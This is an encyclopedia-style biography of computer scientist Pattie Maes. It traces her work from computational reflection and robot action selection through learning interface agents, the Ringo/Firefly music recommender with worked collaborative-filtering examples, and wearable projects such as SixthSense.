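# Pattie Maes: a career from robots and software agents to the study of chatbots

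## From Brussels to the MIT Artificial Intelligence Lab

Pattie Maes is a Belgian computer scientist whose research combines artificial intelligence (AI) with human-computer interaction, the study of how people and computers work together. In the 1990s she helped create automated recommendation and software agents, which are programs that run continuously on a user's behalf. Today she studies how AI systems affect the people who use them. She received her doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in 1987. She was at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory by 1989 and at the MIT Media Lab by 1991. She is still at the Media Lab as Germeshausen Professor of Media Arts and Sciences and, according to her official Media Lab biography, *Pattie Maes*, co-directs its research programme Advancing Humans with AI (AHA).

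Maes grew up in a suburb of Brussels, the third daughter in a family of six children. Her parents were a doctor and a dentist. She wanted to study biology or architecture, but she reached university during the oil crisis of the late 1970s, when graduates struggled to find work. According to Johnson in *Intelligent Agent. How Pattie Maes almost invented social media*, she chose computer science instead because it would get her a job and because computers were going to matter in every field, so she could still return to biology or architecture later. Computer science did not hold her interest until she took a course on AI in her third year. AI at that time meant modelling human intelligence, so Maes saw it as a subject about people.

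Maes did her doctoral research in the AI Lab that Luc Steels had founded at the VUB in 1982. Steels had started out in languages and literature, gone to MIT in 1977 to study with the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and then worked for the oil-services company Schlumberger on a program that interpreted exploration measurements. In the interview *Luc Steels* he remembers coming home to a country with almost no computer science departments, where mathematicians asked him why he needed computers at all. He imported LISP machines, computers built to run the main AI programming language of the period, which he says were the first in continental Europe. New European research programmes helped fund the lab. At one point it had about thirty people, and it built applications with Belgian companies such as Barco and Bell.

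Many of those applications were expert systems, the best-known product of what researchers called knowledge-based AI. Developers questioned a human specialist, wrote the specialist's knowledge as rules ("if these facts hold, conclude this"), and added an interpreter, a program that applied the rules to the problem a user typed in. Maes (1993) later described the limits of this design in *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence*. A medical diagnosis system had deep competence in only one subject. It had no direct contact with patients, so a user had to describe the case in the system's symbolic language and then act on the answer. It dealt with one problem at a time, and its knowledge stayed as the programmers had left it.

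### Computational reflection

Maes finished her thesis, *Computational Reflection*, under Steels's supervision in January 1987. That October she presented its main ideas at OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming. Computational reflection is a program's ability to inspect and change its own workings while it runs. *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* defines a reflective system as one that is "about itself in a causally connected way".

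A payroll program holds data about employees and instructions for handling that data. A reflective program also holds data about itself, which Maes called its self-representation. The program and its self-representation are causally connected, which means that a change in either produces a matching change in the other. Her example of causal connection is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. Likewise, a reflective program's description of itself is always accurate, and the program alters its own behaviour when it edits that description.

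Maes argued that reflection, a program's computation about itself, had practical uses, though other researchers had treated it as a fascinating puzzle with little technical use. Everyday programs, she said, were already full of it, in performance statistics, debugging aids and the self-modification of learning systems, but programming languages gave programmers no clean place to put it. To find an error, a programmer would insert statements to show what the program was doing, then take them out, often introducing new errors.

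Object-oriented languages had a further difficulty. They build a program from objects, units that bundle data with the procedures for handling it, and languages such as Smalltalk let a single object carry both information about the world and information about its own implementation. Maes gave the example of an object that represents a book and has a slot labelled "Author", which could hold the name of either the person who wrote the book or the person who wrote the object.

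Her solution was 3-KRS, an extension of Steels's language KRS. Every object in 3-KRS has a meta-object. The object holds only information about the thing it stands for, while its meta-object holds information about how the object itself works, including how it inherits properties from more general objects and how the system prints it and makes new copies of it. A meta-object is also an object, so it has its own meta-object, and so on without end. 3-KRS avoids an infinite task by constructing a meta-object only when an operation needs it and using a second, built-in interpreter to handle all standard behaviour.

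The causal connection comes from how the language runs. Before performing an operation on an object, the interpreter checks whether the meta-object specifies a special method for that operation, and if so runs it. The self-representation cannot become inconsistent with the program, because the system uses it to execute the program. Maes acknowledged that the same description has to be both clear enough to reason about and efficient enough to run, and that these demands often conflict. She also discussed an alternative in which the description consists only of statements about the program, such as that it must finish within a certain time, and the interpreter has to work out how to satisfy them. She left open whether anyone could build such a system.

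In her tracing example, a programmer wants to watch the program evaluate one particular message, which is a request that one object sends to another. In 3-KRS the message is itself an object, and its meta-object contains the method for evaluating it. The programmer replaces that meta-object with a ready-made "tracer" meta-object. The tracer inherits everything from the old meta-object except the evaluation method, which it replaces with one that prints some information, evaluates the message exactly as before, and prints more information. Afterwards, the programmer restores the old meta-object. The message itself never changed, so there are no leftover tracing statements to remove.

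A meta-object can also change the rules of the language for a single object. 3-KRS lets an object inherit from only one parent, which is awkward for an object representing Mickey Mouse, who is both a mouse and a human. Maes gave that object a meta-object with its own inheritance method, which searches both parents, without changing the rest of the language.

In *Object-Oriented Reflective Metalevel Architectures*, Foote credits 3-KRS as the first language to bring reflection into an object-oriented framework. Maes's evidence was the running language and small examples like these, which show that the design was feasible. She also claimed that it led to a better style of programming, but she based this on the elegance of the examples and did not measure programmers at work.

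### The move to MIT

After her doctorate, Maes was frustrated with how slowly AI was producing anything practical, and she admired Rodney Brooks, an MIT researcher who built small insect-like robots. *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs*, a 2000 profile in strategy+business, dates her first letter to him to 1989. She told him that she had money and was coming for two months. Brooks then asked her to stay for a year as a visiting professor, and she told Johnson that the year became two.

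Her publications fit that date. The OOPSLA paper of October 1987 gives a Brussels address, and so does *Computational reflection* (Maes, 1988), a survey article for knowledge engineers. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) is MIT AI Lab memo 1180, dated 1 October 1989. A paper from 1991 gives the Media Lab as her address. Printed addresses can lag behind a move, so a short visit in 1988 is possible, but she was working with the AI Lab by October 1989 at the latest. A two-year stay from 1989 would also fit the Media Lab address in 1991. The profile mistakenly places her first stay at the Media Lab. Her MIT Media Lab biography lists the early posts, visiting professor and research scientist, at the AI Lab.

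The extended AI Lab had around forty researchers in the late 1980s, and Maes was the only woman. According to the biography, she worked there with Minsky and Brooks. She already had a link to Minsky through Steels, who had been his student. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky had described intelligence as the product of many small, mindless agents. Maes started from that idea in her next project, a control system for a robot.

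### Robots without a model of the world

Since 1985, Brooks's group had been building robots from many simple behaviours tied to sensors, with no central model of the world, an unusual approach called behaviour-based robotics. Maes preferred the wider term behaviour-based AI because she thought the approach suited any system that has to pursue several goals in a changing and unpredictable environment, whether or not it has a body.

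Maes illustrated the contrast with the example of a robot that patrols offices. In the knowledge-based version, a perception module combines all the sensor readings into a model of the room that includes the locations of the robot, the chairs and the tables. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that, according to the model, should take the robot to the door without a collision. An execution module carries out the sequence and returns control to the planner if something goes wrong.

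The behaviour-based version runs several modules at the same time, without a planner or a model of the room. One module recognises doors and steers through them, another follows walls, and another avoids obstacles, each with its own connections to sensors and motors. A few wires between the modules settle conflicts, so that avoiding obstacles overrides going through doors, which overrides following walls. To someone watching, the robot seems to follow a plan. Even wall-following may not have a module of its own. A robot by the MIT researcher Maja Mataric followed walls by combining two modules, one that steered towards the wall when it was too far away and another that steered away when it was too close.

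The argument for this design is that it is faster and more robust. A knowledge-based robot has to perceive every change in the room, update its model and plan before it can react, and if perception fails, the later steps fail too. A behaviour-based robot can lose a module and keep working, though less well. Maes found Brooks's demonstrations of these advantages convincing, but she was more cautious about the approach as a whole. She wrote that the two kinds of AI mostly studied different problems, and that neither had shown much success with the other's. Behaviour-based AI had working prototypes but was far from "a solid, systematic methodology", and she did not think it would scale without a theory of how simple modules combine.

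### The action selection network

Fixed priorities work for the office patrol because its designer can say in advance that avoiding a chair matters more than following a wall. They work less well when a robot has several goals whose urgency changes. Maes used the term "action selection" for the general problem of how a robot or program with several possible actions and goals decides what to do next. A rover collecting soil on Mars faces this problem constantly. It cannot fully predict its surroundings and has too little computing time to find the best action, so it has to settle for a good one.

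In *How to Do the Right Thing*, Maes proposed a mechanism that uses explicit descriptions of what each action requires and changes, as a traditional planner does, but has no central process that reasons its way to a decision, as in a behaviour-based robot. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) explains the mechanism using the example of a robot whose two goals are to sand a board and to spray-paint itself.

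The robot consists of competence modules, each responsible for one small skill. Each module has lists of the conditions that must hold before it can run, the facts it is expected to make true and the facts it is expected to make false. The module "pick up board" requires the board to be within reach and the hand to be empty. After it runs, the board is in the hand, and the two starting conditions no longer hold. Each module also has an activation level, a number that rises and falls.

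These lists determine how the modules connect. "Pick up board" creates a condition that "sand board" requires, so each module has a link to the other. "Put down board" would undo that condition, so "sand board" has an inhibiting link to "put down board".

A module in the network gains activation when its conditions match what the robot senses, so a board within reach raises the activation of "pick up board". A module also gains activation from each goal it could achieve, in proportion to the goal's strength. In Maes's example, sanding the board has strength 40 and self-painting has strength 90. An achieved goal, such as a sanded board, becomes a protected goal and reduces the activation of any module that would undo it.

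The modules then pass activation among themselves. A module that can run passes activation forward to the modules it would make possible, while one that cannot run yet passes it backward to the modules that could supply its missing conditions. Every module also takes activation away from modules that would undo a condition it depends on. After each round, a decay function keeps the total activation within bounds.

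At each time step, the robot performs the action of the module with the highest activation among those whose conditions all hold and whose activation exceeds a threshold θ. It breaks ties at random. The chosen module's activation then drops to zero.

When the robot has an empty hand and a board in front of it, the goal sends activation to "sand board". That action cannot run because the robot is not holding the board, so it passes activation back to "pick up board". Seeing the board also activates "pick up board", whose level crosses the threshold, and the robot picks up the board. Now "sand board" can run. It has been accumulating activation all along and is suppressing "put down board", so the robot sands the board. The robot has carried out two steps in the right order without containing a two-step plan. Maes reported that longer sequences arise in the same way, as activation spreading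 forward from the situation meets activation spreading backward from the goals.

Five numbers tune the behaviour of the whole network. A high threshold θ lets activation spread for longer before the robot acts, so the robot looks further ahead but reacts more slowly. The parameter γ sets the influence of goals, φ the influence of the senses, and δ the strength of inhibition. If δ is larger than γ, avoiding conflicts between goals counts for more than achieving those goals. The fifth, π, sets how much activation carries over from one moment to the next, and so how firmly the robot sticks to what it is already doing.

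This flexibility was also a weakness, because Maes had to set the parameters by trial and error, which she found very difficult in some cases, and start again whenever the task or the environment changed. Her remedy in 1991 was a second network of the same type, whose actions were to observe the first network and adjust its parameters. She called the first network the object level and the second the meta-level. Much as in her thesis, one part of the system monitors and modifies another while it runs.

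The hardest test of Maes's network came from Toby Tyrrell at the University of Edinburgh, who had built a detailed simulation of an animal in the wild. At any moment the animal might need to graze, walk to a water hole or stay still to avoid being noticed by a predator. Tyrrell (1994), in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, ran the network in this world, which he considered a rather severe test, and found deficiencies that he traced to the way the mechanism computes its choices. Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, reported that a system organised as a hierarchy did better in the same simulated world than systems that keep every behaviour active at once. That finding counts against a premise that Maes shared with Brooks and many others in the field.

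Maes had in a sense asked for such a test. In 1993 she complained that researchers kept proposing models of action selection without an agreed list of requirements for comparing them, and Tyrrell's simulation supplied a common trial. Her survey of the field, *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994), came out the same year as his article. It does not reply to him, but it contains the best available defence of her mechanism. She wrote that no architecture is best in all respects, and that the useful question is which one is the simplest solution for a given class of problems. On that view, a network that fails to control a simulated wild animal may still suit a robot that has to sand a board. But Maes had introduced the mechanism as a general answer to the problem of action selection, and this defence required her to say where it applied.

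In *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, Rhodes found the network fast, robust and good at handling conflicting goals, but ran into trouble when he tried more sophisticated planning tasks. The modules have no variables, so a robot that has to pick up a board, a sander and a spray gun needs a separate module for each, and the number of modules soon becomes unmanageable. Rhodes proposed an extension that lets modules refer to objects more generally.

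### Genghis learns to walk

In the board-sanding example, a programmer supplies all the links between modules. Maes noted that a robot could also learn such links from experience, and cited her work with Brooks on Genghis, a six-legged walking robot, as evidence.

Genghis could walk before it learned anything. In *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) had described a series of control networks, each added to the last, that let the robot walk over rough terrain and follow a person by infrared. Brooks had designed every stage with care, and he compared the result to the skills that evolution builds into an animal before birth.

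Maes and Brooks (1990), in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, replaced the designed coordination with learning from positive and negative feedback. The robot starts with a set of behaviours and learns when to use them. For each behaviour, the algorithm looks for the conditions under which activating it maximises the probability of positive feedback and minimises that of negative feedback. For example, swinging a leg forward may carry the robot ahead when the neighbouring legs are on the ground but tip it over when they are in the air.

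The algorithm worked on the physical robot, which learned to coordinate its legs to walk forward. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told strategy+business that the robot insect stumbled at first but eventually learned to walk. He stressed that Brooks's group worked with a whole machine in the real world when much of the field relied on simulation. The achievement was still narrow, because Genghis learned only to coordinate its leg movements and did not invent them.

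Having six legs also helped. In 1993, Taylor tried the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot* and found that it could not learn to coordinate its legs so that it never fell over. A six-legged robot can lift three legs and stand securely on the other three. A four-legged robot that lifts two has to balance on the line between the other two, so far fewer combinations of movements are safe.

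By 1991 Maes had left the AI Lab for the Media Lab, where she turned from robots to software agents. She built the agents the same way, from small modules that learn when to act.

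## Software agents, music recommendations and Firefly

Maes founded the Software Agents group at the Media Lab in 1991 because she wanted AI to be directly useful to people. She later told Johnson that AI researchers at the time were "just creating intelligent systems for the sake of making more intelligent systems". She was more interested in how technology could help people remember things, make decisions and find others worth talking to. She called this goal intelligence augmentation, which meant using computers to extend people's abilities rather than building machines that think alone.

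Maes's approach was to use software agents. In a late-1990s interview with John Brockman for Edge, a website of conversations with scientists, her simplest example was a fridge that keeps track of the milk and reminds its owner to buy more when they drive past the supermarket. Such an agent does not need to be intelligent to be useful, because people are bad at keeping track of many things at once.

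strategy+business links the founding of the group to the promise of the Web, but few people had heard of the Web in 1991, and Maes told Johnson that the work began before browsers existed. Some of her earliest agents handled electronic mail and calendars.

### Assistants that learn by watching

Most software of the period relied on direct manipulation, in which the user starts every task with a click or a command and monitors everything that happens. Maes thought this would overwhelm untrained users as people used computers for more of daily life. In her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, she proposed adding a second style of interaction, modelled on working with a personal assistant. According to Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the article, she identified competence and trust as the two problems to solve in building any such agent.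 Competence is how the agent gets the knowledge it needs to help, and trust is how the user can feel comfortable delegating to it.

Existing agents got their knowledge in one of two ways. Some ran rules written by the user, for example to sort mail into folders, so the user had to notice where an agent could help, write the rules and keep them up to date. Others, like expert systems, came with built-in knowledge, which was expensive to provide and did not adapt to the individual user.

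Maes and the MIT student Robyn Kozierok tried a third way. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described a mail assistant and a calendar assistant that started with very little knowledge and learned from the user's actions. Whenever the user does something with a message, the mail agent stores the action with a description of the situation, such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied. When a new message arrives, the agent compares it with the stored situations, giving more weight to features that have predicted the user's actions well. For example, the sender gets a large weight if it has been a good guide to where the user files messages. The agent then takes the closest few situations, perhaps five, and predicts the action with the most support among them.

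The agent also calculates its confidence, which is high when many of the closest situations are very similar to the new one and led to the same action. The user sets two thresholds for each type of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action and waits for approval. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and logs the action in a report the user can inspect.

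If a user nearly always files messages from a certain mailing list in the same folder, the agent offers to file the next one after some examples, and files them on its own after more. The user can set a much higher "do-it" threshold for deleting messages, because a deletion is harder to undo. If the user rejects a suggestion and does something else, the agent can store that action as a new example. The user can also train the agent directly by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to a folder.

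This method needs users who repeat themselves, since otherwise there is no pattern to find. It also needs users whose habits differ from one another. Maes and Kozierok noted that if everyone handled mail the same way, an engineer might do better to build the knowledge in once for all of them.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and the leading advocate of direct manipulation, objected that a sophisticated, independent agent would make users feel they had lost control and no longer understood what their computer was doing. Maes and Kozierok accepted this criticism of agents that are highly capable from the start. Their agent gains responsibility gradually, so the user has time to learn how it makes decisions, and it can justify a suggestion by showing similar past cases where the user did the same thing.

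The thresholds address the concern about control well, but the concern about understanding less well, because the user sees the similar cases but not the statistics the agent used to judge them similar. Shneiderman and Maes continued the argument in public debates in 1997. At Microsoft, Horvitz (1999) looked for ways to combine agents with direct manipulation, and warned against using complex reasoning to patch a fundamentally poor design.

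By 1994 Maes had given agents another way to learn, by asking other users' agents for advice. In a 1995 MIT News article, *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, she described agents that post questions to one another on a bulletin board and learn which of the others give good advice. The best-known program from her team, the Autonomous Agents group, used the same idea to recommend music.

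### Ringo

The group's first recommender worked by email and suggested science fiction novels. The music recommender that followed, Ringo, opened to the public on 1 July 1994. The name HOMR, short for Helpful Online Music Recommendation service, came later. Ringo had a Web address by September 1994, although Johnson describes Ringo as the email version and HOMR as the Web version.

Johnson also credits the student Carl Feynman (whom he calls Karl) with creating Ringo. *Social Information Filtering* (Shardanand and Maes, 1995) credits Feynman with some of the initial ideas and one of the algorithms. Upendra Shardanand wrote his master's thesis on the system under Maes's supervision.

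Ringo used collaborative filtering, which means recommending items to a person based on the ratings of people with similar tastes, so it needed no information about the music itself. Other filtering programs of the time mostly examined the content of an item, for example by searching for keywords in an article. Computers could not yet analyse music in this way, and a keyword search cannot tell a good article from a bad one on the same subject.

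A new user received a list of 125 artists and rated the familiar ones from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7 ("BOOM! One of my FAVORITE few!"). The midpoint, 4, meant "Doesn't turn me on, doesn't bother me". Part of the list was made up of artists many people had already rated, so that any two users would have some ratings in common. The rest were chosen at random, so that obscure artists could get ratings too.

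Ringo then had to measure how similar two users were. A standard measure is the Pearson correlation, which compares each rating with that user's own average. This can mislead. If one listener rates three artists 7, 6 and 5 and another rates them 3, 2 and 1, their Pearson correlation is a perfect 1, although the first likes all three artists and the second dislikes them all. Shardanand and Maes therefore replaced the averages with the midpoint of the scale. For users x and y, the constrained Pearson correlation is

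r = Σ(Uₓ − 4)(Uᵧ − 4) / √( Σ(Uₓ − 4)² × Σ(Uᵧ − 4)² )

where Uₓ and Uᵧ are the two users' ratings of the same artist, and each sum runs over the artists that both have rated. An artist raises the correlation only if both users like it or both dislike it. For the two listeners above, r is −0.71.

As an example, take three invented users. Anna has not heard Tori Amos, and Ringo has to predict her rating.

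| | Beatles | AC/DC | Beach Boys | Tori Amos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 2 | 5 | ? |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Subtracting 4 from the shared ratings gives 3, −2 and 1 for Anna, 2, −3 and 0 for Ben, and 2, −1 and −2 for Carla. Anna's correlation with Ben is (6 + 6 + 0) / √(14 × 13), or 0.89. Her correlation with Carla is (6 + 2 − 2) / √(14 × 9), or 0.53.

Ringo ignores users whose correlation falls below a threshold L and averages the ratings of the others, weighted by correlation. If L is 0.5, both Ben and Carla count, and the prediction is (0.89 × 6 + 0.53 × 3) / (0.89 + 0.53), or about 4.9. If L is 0.6, only Ben counts and the prediction is 6. A higher threshold limits the average to more similar users, but Ringo then cannot make predictions for some artists because none of those users has rated them.

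Shardanand and Maes tested the method on the profiles of 1,000 users, which covered 1,876 artists. They hid a random 20% of each person's ratings and predicted them from the remaining 80%, which averaged 106 artists per user. For comparison, they predicted each hidden rating from the artist's average score among all users.

They also tried three other algorithms: the ordinary Pearson correlation, Feynman's method (which measures the mean squared difference between two users' ratings), and an artist-to-artist method, which predicts a user's rating of one artist from the same user's ratings of artists with similar ratings overall. The table gives some of their results. Errors are in points on the seven-point scale, and "strong" ratings are 1, 2, 6 or 7.

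| Method | Mean error, all ratings | Mean error, strong ratings | Share of ratings it could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's average score | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Mean squared difference (L = 2.0) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Pearson, no threshold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Pearson (L = 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 95% |
| Constrained Pearson (L = 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 97% |
| Constrained Pearson (L = 0.6) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 91% |
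| Artist-to-artist (L = 0.7) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 65% |

An artist's average rating seems to predict people's ratings fairly well overall because most artists average about 4. It does badly on artists that a person loves or hates, the ones that matter for a recommendation. The constrained Pearson method cut the error on these from 1.8 to 1.2 and could still predict 91% of the hidden ratings, so Shardanand and Maes judged it the best overall. It beat the ordinary Pearson method with a threshold by only about a tenth of a point, but the advantage of personal recommendations over averages is much clearer.

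But all the hidden ratings were for artists that the users already knew and had chosen to rate, so the test could not show whether people would enjoy music that was new to them. For that, Shardanand and Maes relied on mail from users. In the first weeks, they complained about poor recommendations. As more people joined and close matches became easier to find, more users called Ringo "unnervingly accurate", but many newcomers were still disappointed until they had rated a second or third batch of artists. By September 1994 Ringo had 2,100 users, who had helped to expand its database from 575 artists to more than 3,000.

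Before Ringo, a similar system called Tapestry let people request Usenet messages that particular readers had approved, but users had to know whose taste to trust. GroupLens, which other researchers developed at about the same time as Ringo, used the ordinary Pearson correlation to find similar readers automatically.

The term "collaborative filtering" was not new either. David Goldberg and the other developers of Tapestry had used it in the title of a 1992 article. Maes told Johnson that she first called her technique "social filtering", until somebody said it sounded like Nazis. She and Shardanand used "social information filtering" in their paper, and she later adopted "collaborative filtering".

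### Firefly

Companies normally commercialised the Media Lab's inventions, but Maes could not interest any in this one. In March 1995 she and a group of MIT and Harvard Business School graduates and students founded Agents Inc., later renamed Firefly Network. Shardanand became its chief technology officer and Nick Grouf, a recent Harvard graduate, its chief executive. Maes initially worked there one day a week and never ran the company.

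The Firefly website opened in October 1995 with music recommendations and later added films. A related site, Boston Eats, recommended restaurants. Maes used Boston Eats to explain to Brockman why an average rating is not enough. She liked brains and kidneys, which many Americans find disgusting, so she wanted advice from people who liked them too.

To support the recommendations, the company added profile pages, then messaging, then groups. Shardanand told Johnson that they had "inadvertently built this social network". People used it to meet others with the same obscure tastes, and Maes remembers that several marriages resulted.

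Firefly also licensed its technology to Barnes & Noble, Yahoo and others. Its business depended on a growing store of personal data, so the company developed Firefly Passport, which let users choose which parts of their profile each website could access. With Netscape, it proposed the Open Profiling Standard to the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the Web, and Microsoft later joined. Under the proposal, a user's profile would sit in the browser and belong to the user. A website would have to request each item, such as age or taste in music, and the user could refuse. Maes called it "cookies done in the right way", because cookies do not show people what information a site is seeking.

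On 9 April 1998 Microsoft agreed to buy Firefly. In its announcement, Microsoft (1998) presented Firefly almost entirely as a privacy business and did not disclose the price. strategy+business reports a stock swap worth $40 million, while Internet News' *Microsoft to Acquire Firefly* (1998) cites reports of a lower figure.

The profile in strategy+business suggests that Firefly sold too early. Its competitor Net Perceptions, which supplied Amazon with similar technology, went public in 1999 and was worth more than $1.7 billion in January 2000, though its value had fallen to nearly $400 million by June. But Firefly may not have been able to wait. According to Internet News, its results had been disappointing, and analysts doubted that it could continue without a large injection of cash.

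Microsoft closed the Firefly website in August 1999. Tech Monitor reported that usage had been dwindling and that Microsoft had moved the technology and engineers to Passport, its service for signing in to many websites with one account. That October, Microsoft (1999) was promoting Passport to online shops as a way to streamline purchases. Firefly's technology had begun as a way for people to control their data, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, later filed a privacy complaint about Passport with the US Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC's *Microsoft Passport Investigation Docket*, the commission responded favourably.

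### Later companies

Soon after the sale, Maes founded Frictionless Commerce with Rob Guttman from her research group and Alex Kleiner, a student at MIT's business school. Firefly's software suggested what a person might like, while Frictionless helped people who already knew what type of product they wanted. It collected offers from across the Web and compared them on price, delivery time, warranty and other criteria the shopper chose.

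Her next company, Open Ratings, rated suppliers using feedback from their customers. A chemical company looking for materials, for example, could check whether a bidder delivered on time. Maes expected that software agents would eventually negotiate purchases and would need such ratings to decide which companies to deal with. Much later, her doctoral student Natan Linder founded Tulip, which makes software for factories, with Rony Kubat.

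In 2000 Maes told strategy+business that she planned to leave the Media Lab within 18 months to spend more time on her companies and with her husband and two young sons. She thought researchers no longer needed a university to introduce new technology, but she ended up staying at the lab.

### Extensions and amputations

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, rejected the idea of software agents. He argued that people who treat a program as intelligent lower their own standards to make it look smart. He and Maes debated this on the website HotWired. In the Edge interview, Brockman raised the similar criticism that agents make people less human.

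Maes answered that an agent does not need a face or a personality, and that most of her group's agents had neither. She had chosen the word "agent", in the sense of a travel agent, to remind people that they were delegating and that the result might differ from what they would have done themselves.

Lanier's main concern was how people change when they rely on agents, rather than how agents look or what to call them. Maes came closer to addressing this when she adapted a remark by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan: "every extension of ourselves is an amputation". She said that people with pocket calculators had lost the tricks earlier generations used to do complicated sums in their heads. She did not mind losing some abilities, such as keeping track of the milk. In other cases she advised caution, either because the ability was worth keeping or the agent was not good enough to do the whole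 job.

A software agent that selects news articles based on what someone has read will offer a narrower and narrower range, until the person reads only one type of story. Maes's group built two versions of a personalised newspaper to illustrate the problem. The first showed only the articles the agent selected. The second showed the complete newspaper and highlighted the articles the agent predicted would interest the reader, including small items deep inside the paper. Readers of the second version would not miss those items and could still come across something unexpected.

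Maes believed that good interface design could keep a tool that extends an ability from making people lose that ability. She did not tell Brockman how people used the two versions, and a hurried reader could easily look only at the highlights. She began to run experiments on overreliance much later.

Brockman was more worried about who would own the agents. He predicted that companies would run them, sell what they learned about people and give it to governments. Maes replied that the information had to belong to the user alone, and that the Open Profiling Standard would make this possible. When he asked whether it was naive to expect that, she said no. More than twenty years later, she told Johnson that her group had seen collecting data about people as a way to help them, and had been "a little bit naive" about how others would use it in the long run.

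## The Fluid Interfaces group, teaching and honours

The Software Agents group continued after Maes moved on. By about 2005, she was running a different group, Ambient Intelligence, while Henry Lieberman, a research scientist who had worked with her since the 1990s, directed Software Agents. MIT Media Lab's *Featured Project Archive* lists projects from both groups. Software Agents has since closed, and *MIT Media Lab historic research groups* (Beckmann, 2025) lists it among the lab's past groups. Maes's group had become Fluid Interfaces by 2009.

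Ambient intelligence means building sensors and computing into everyday objects and places, so that people can get information without sitting down at a computer. In MediaPost's *Making media at MIT*, Maes described wristbands containing radio tags. When two wearers shook hands, each would hear through an earpiece where the other worked and what they had in common. Her agents of the 1990s needed data only about a user's mail, calendar or taste in music, while these devices also had to detect where the user was and who or what was nearby.

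In 2012 Maes told Legg, in *Pattie Maes #1*, that people now used computers to learn, see friends and look after their health, but still operated them through a desktop metaphor from a time when computers were just better calculators. A laptop or phone also made users shift their whole attention to it. An early version of MIT Media Lab's *Fluid Interfaces* page accordingly described the group's aim as fitting digital information more naturally into physical life.

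The group later shifted its focus from interfaces to the abilities of the people using them. It returned to intelligence augmentation, this time with wearable devices. On its current MIT Media Lab page, the group argues that devices deliver the world's information but do not help with skills such as attention, memory, learning and reasoning. MIT ILP's *Principal Investigator Patricia Maes* also lists decision-making.

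Many of the group's projects focused on one of these abilities. To help with decisions, Niaja Farve and Maes built Food Attack, which showed health messages on a head-mounted display while the wearer was choosing a snack, and they reported that the messages were effective. To help with attention, Judith Amores, Xavier Benavides and others built PsychicVR, a virtual world in which players gained powers when a headband detected that they were concentrating. To help with learning, NeuroChat, a recent AI tutor, uses brain signals to estimate how engaged a student is and adjusts its answers to match. In a pilot study with 24 people, it raised engagement but had no immediate effect on how much they learned.

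### SixthSense

The group's best-known invention was SixthSense, a wearable device that projected information onto whatever was in front of the wearer. Pranav Mistry, one of Maes's students, led the work, and Maes presented it at the TED conference in February 2009. According to Sittingo's *Unveiling the "Sixth Sense," game-changing wearable tech*, it was "the buzz of TED".

The wearer hung a small camera and a pocket projector around the neck, connected them to a phone-sized computer, and put coloured markers on the fingertips. The markers helped because software of that time had difficulty finding a bare hand in video but could easily find a patch of bright red or blue. The software tracked each colour through the video and compared its path with a set of known gestures. When the wearer made a frame with thumbs and index fingers, for example, the camera took a photograph. When the wearer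 drew a circle on the wrist, the projector displayed a watch there.

SixthSense also had to identify what the wearer was looking at. If the wearer picked up a product in a supermarket, the system tried to recognise it from its appearance or a printed marker. It then looked the product up on the internet and projected a green or orange light according to criteria the wearer had chosen. It could also show a book's Amazon rating on the cover, play a video on a newspaper page or warn of a delay on a boarding pass. When the wearer met someone, the system would project words about that person onto their clothes.

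The parts cost about $350, so the demonstration was strong evidence that such a device was possible, but much weaker evidence that people would want one. A small projector's image is hard to see in daylight, and everyone nearby can read it. The demonstration also did not test whether shoppers made better choices when they saw a green light on their groceries.

Mistry promised in 2009 to let people build their own SixthSense, and he later published the software. In 2012 he joined Samsung, where he worked on its first Galaxy Gear smartwatch. No company sold SixthSense. The closest product was probably the AI Pin from the start-up Humane, a device worn on the chest with a camera and a projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. It went on sale in 2024 to poor reviews, and Humane withdrew it in February 2025.

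Projection was more successful from a fixed position. In the related project LuminAR, Natan Linder, Rony Kubat and Maes put a projector, camera and wireless computer into a bulb that screwed into an ordinary light fitting and turned the surface below into a screen. They then adapted the hardware to guide factory workers and reduce errors. Factories can control their lighting and have a clear reason to pay for fewer mistakes. Linder and Kubat continued to focus on factories when they founded Tulip.

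### From the Remembrance Agent to Memoro

Before SixthSense, which helped with what the wearer could see, Maes's group was already working on ways to help people recall things they had seen, read or heard. In the mid-1990s Bradley Rhodes, the student who also extended her action selection network, built the Remembrance Agent. It ran continuously beside a text editor and showed a few one-line suggestions at the bottom of the screen, each pointing to an old email, note or paper that might be relevant to what the user was writing. The user did not have to search, or even know there was something to look for.

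To choose its suggestions, the program took the text around the cursor every few seconds and looked for stored documents that shared words with it. A word counted for more if it appeared often in a document and rarely in the collection as a whole. If a user wrote "Genghis fell over again during the test", thousands of old messages might contain "again" and "test", but only a handful would contain "Genghis", so the program would rank those messages highest. It would miss an equally useful note that called Genghis "the six-legged robot", unless the note shared other distinctive words with the new sentence.

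Rhodes then made a wearable version with a small display in front of the eye and a keyboard for one hand. It could match the place, the people present and the time as well as words, so walking into a colleague's office could bring up notes from the last meeting there. Johnson quotes Maes describing much the same idea in 2022. During an interview, the software would bring up her notes and emails from earlier conversations with the interviewer.

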